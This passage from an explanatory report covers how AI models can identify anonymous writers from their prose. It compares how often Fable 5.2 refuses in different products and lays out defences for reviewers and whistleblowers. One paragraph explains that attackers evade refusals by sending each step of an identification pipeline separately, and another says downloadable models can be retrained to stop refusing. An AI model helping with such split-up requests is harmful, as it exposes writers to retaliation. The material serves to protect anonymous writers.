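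AI companies can have their models refuse to name writers, but how often the models refuse currently depends heavily on the product. When Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer on 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but on only 14 through the programming interface that lets other software use the model. The researchers then tested 500 comments with a short question and with a longer request.

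| Request | Product | Named someone | Named the right person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 |
| Short | Programming interface | 296 | 157 | 77 |
| Longer | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 |
| Longer | Programming interface | 480 | 181 | 16 |

The model was the same each time, so Anthropic could evidently make it refuse more often. Its most common stated reason for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person, and refusals did prevent many such mistakes. Correct names fell from 181 in the last row to 22 in the first, and wrong names fell from 299 to 12, which may be the larger benefit for bystanders.

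A direct question about who wrote a text is fairly easy to recognise, although some people have good reasons to ask it, such as a reader trying to trace an unsigned poem. A search that identifies a writer by facts is much harder to spot, because each step of Lermen and colleagues' system, such as summarising posts or comparing profiles, looks like a request that recruiters and customer service departments make every day. An attacker can send each step separately, so no single request mentions identifying anyone. Lermen and colleagues are rightly pessimistic about blocking this.

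Refusals are still worth having because they hinder strangers who have a chat model but lack the skill or patience to build such a system. For now, they would also make the strongest tools unavailable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, named the right account for only about 5% of the Reddit comments. Once downloadable models catch up, refusals will protect writers much less, since people can retrain a model they run themselves to stop refusing.

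### Peer review and whistleblowing

Academic institutions can withhold some of the evidence attackers use. Access to a public list of reviewers raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on ICML reviews from 55% to 76%. Conferences could stop publishing such lists, or combine several years of reviewers in one list. Reviewers would lose some public credit, and most of the risk would remain.

Editors could go further and send authors a single report in the editor's own words. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 68% of ordinary private reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which summarise other people's reviews. The meta-reviews were much shorter and came from only two people, so the comparison is rough. The stronger reason to expect protection is that the authors would never see the reviewers' prose. But the editor would need more time and might leave out a technical objection that the authors need to answer.

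Letting AI write a peer review also hides the reviewer, but it can change the verdict. A detection company estimated that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. A reviewer who wants only a disguise can form an opinion first, then check that the rewritten review still expresses it.

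Whistleblowing offices can protect a writer as editors do. A trained officer takes the employee's report, investigates, and gives managers the facts in the officer's own words. Few people then see the original text, and the hospital's management has nothing to compare with staff emails. The EU's whistleblower directive generally requires such offices to keep confidential any information that could reveal who made the report. Now that software can be used to identify a writer from prose, that duty arguably covers the original wording. A journalist can provide similar protection by retelling the account. In either case, the employee has to trust one person completely, and the facts may still reveal who the employee is.

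### Choosing a defence

| Attacker | Most useful measures | Measures that help little |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with a shortlist | Details that fit many staff; an outside officer or journalist who retells the facts | Deleting old posts; refusals; rewriting alone |
| Harasser with one target | A new name with different subjects and no shared facts; rewriting | Limits on bulk collection |
| State or platform | Hiding login and network records; a local rewriting model; few posts per name | Refusals |
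| Stranger with a chat model | Rewriting; refusals; little signed writing online | Deleting text that models have already learned from |

The nurse's main concern is the hospital, which already has the articles, the emails and perhaps a shortlist of 25. The nurse should therefore first consider which facts could identify the writer. "Two of us for eleven patients" on a particular Tuesday points to the few people who worked that shift. If the staffing records support it, the nurse could wait until spring and write that nurses had more than five patients each on nine nights that winter. That would still be evidence, but anyone who had seen the rotas could have written it.

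After that, rewriting is worth doing. The nurse can use a local model on a private computer, ask for a plain style that doesn't resemble any one person's, correct by hand any numbers or claims the model changed, and publish a few posts instead of 30. If the complaint makes sense only with the details of one shift, no tool will stop colleagues who worked that shift from identifying the nurse. It would then be safer to take the complaint to a regulator that can investigate without publishing the nurse's account.
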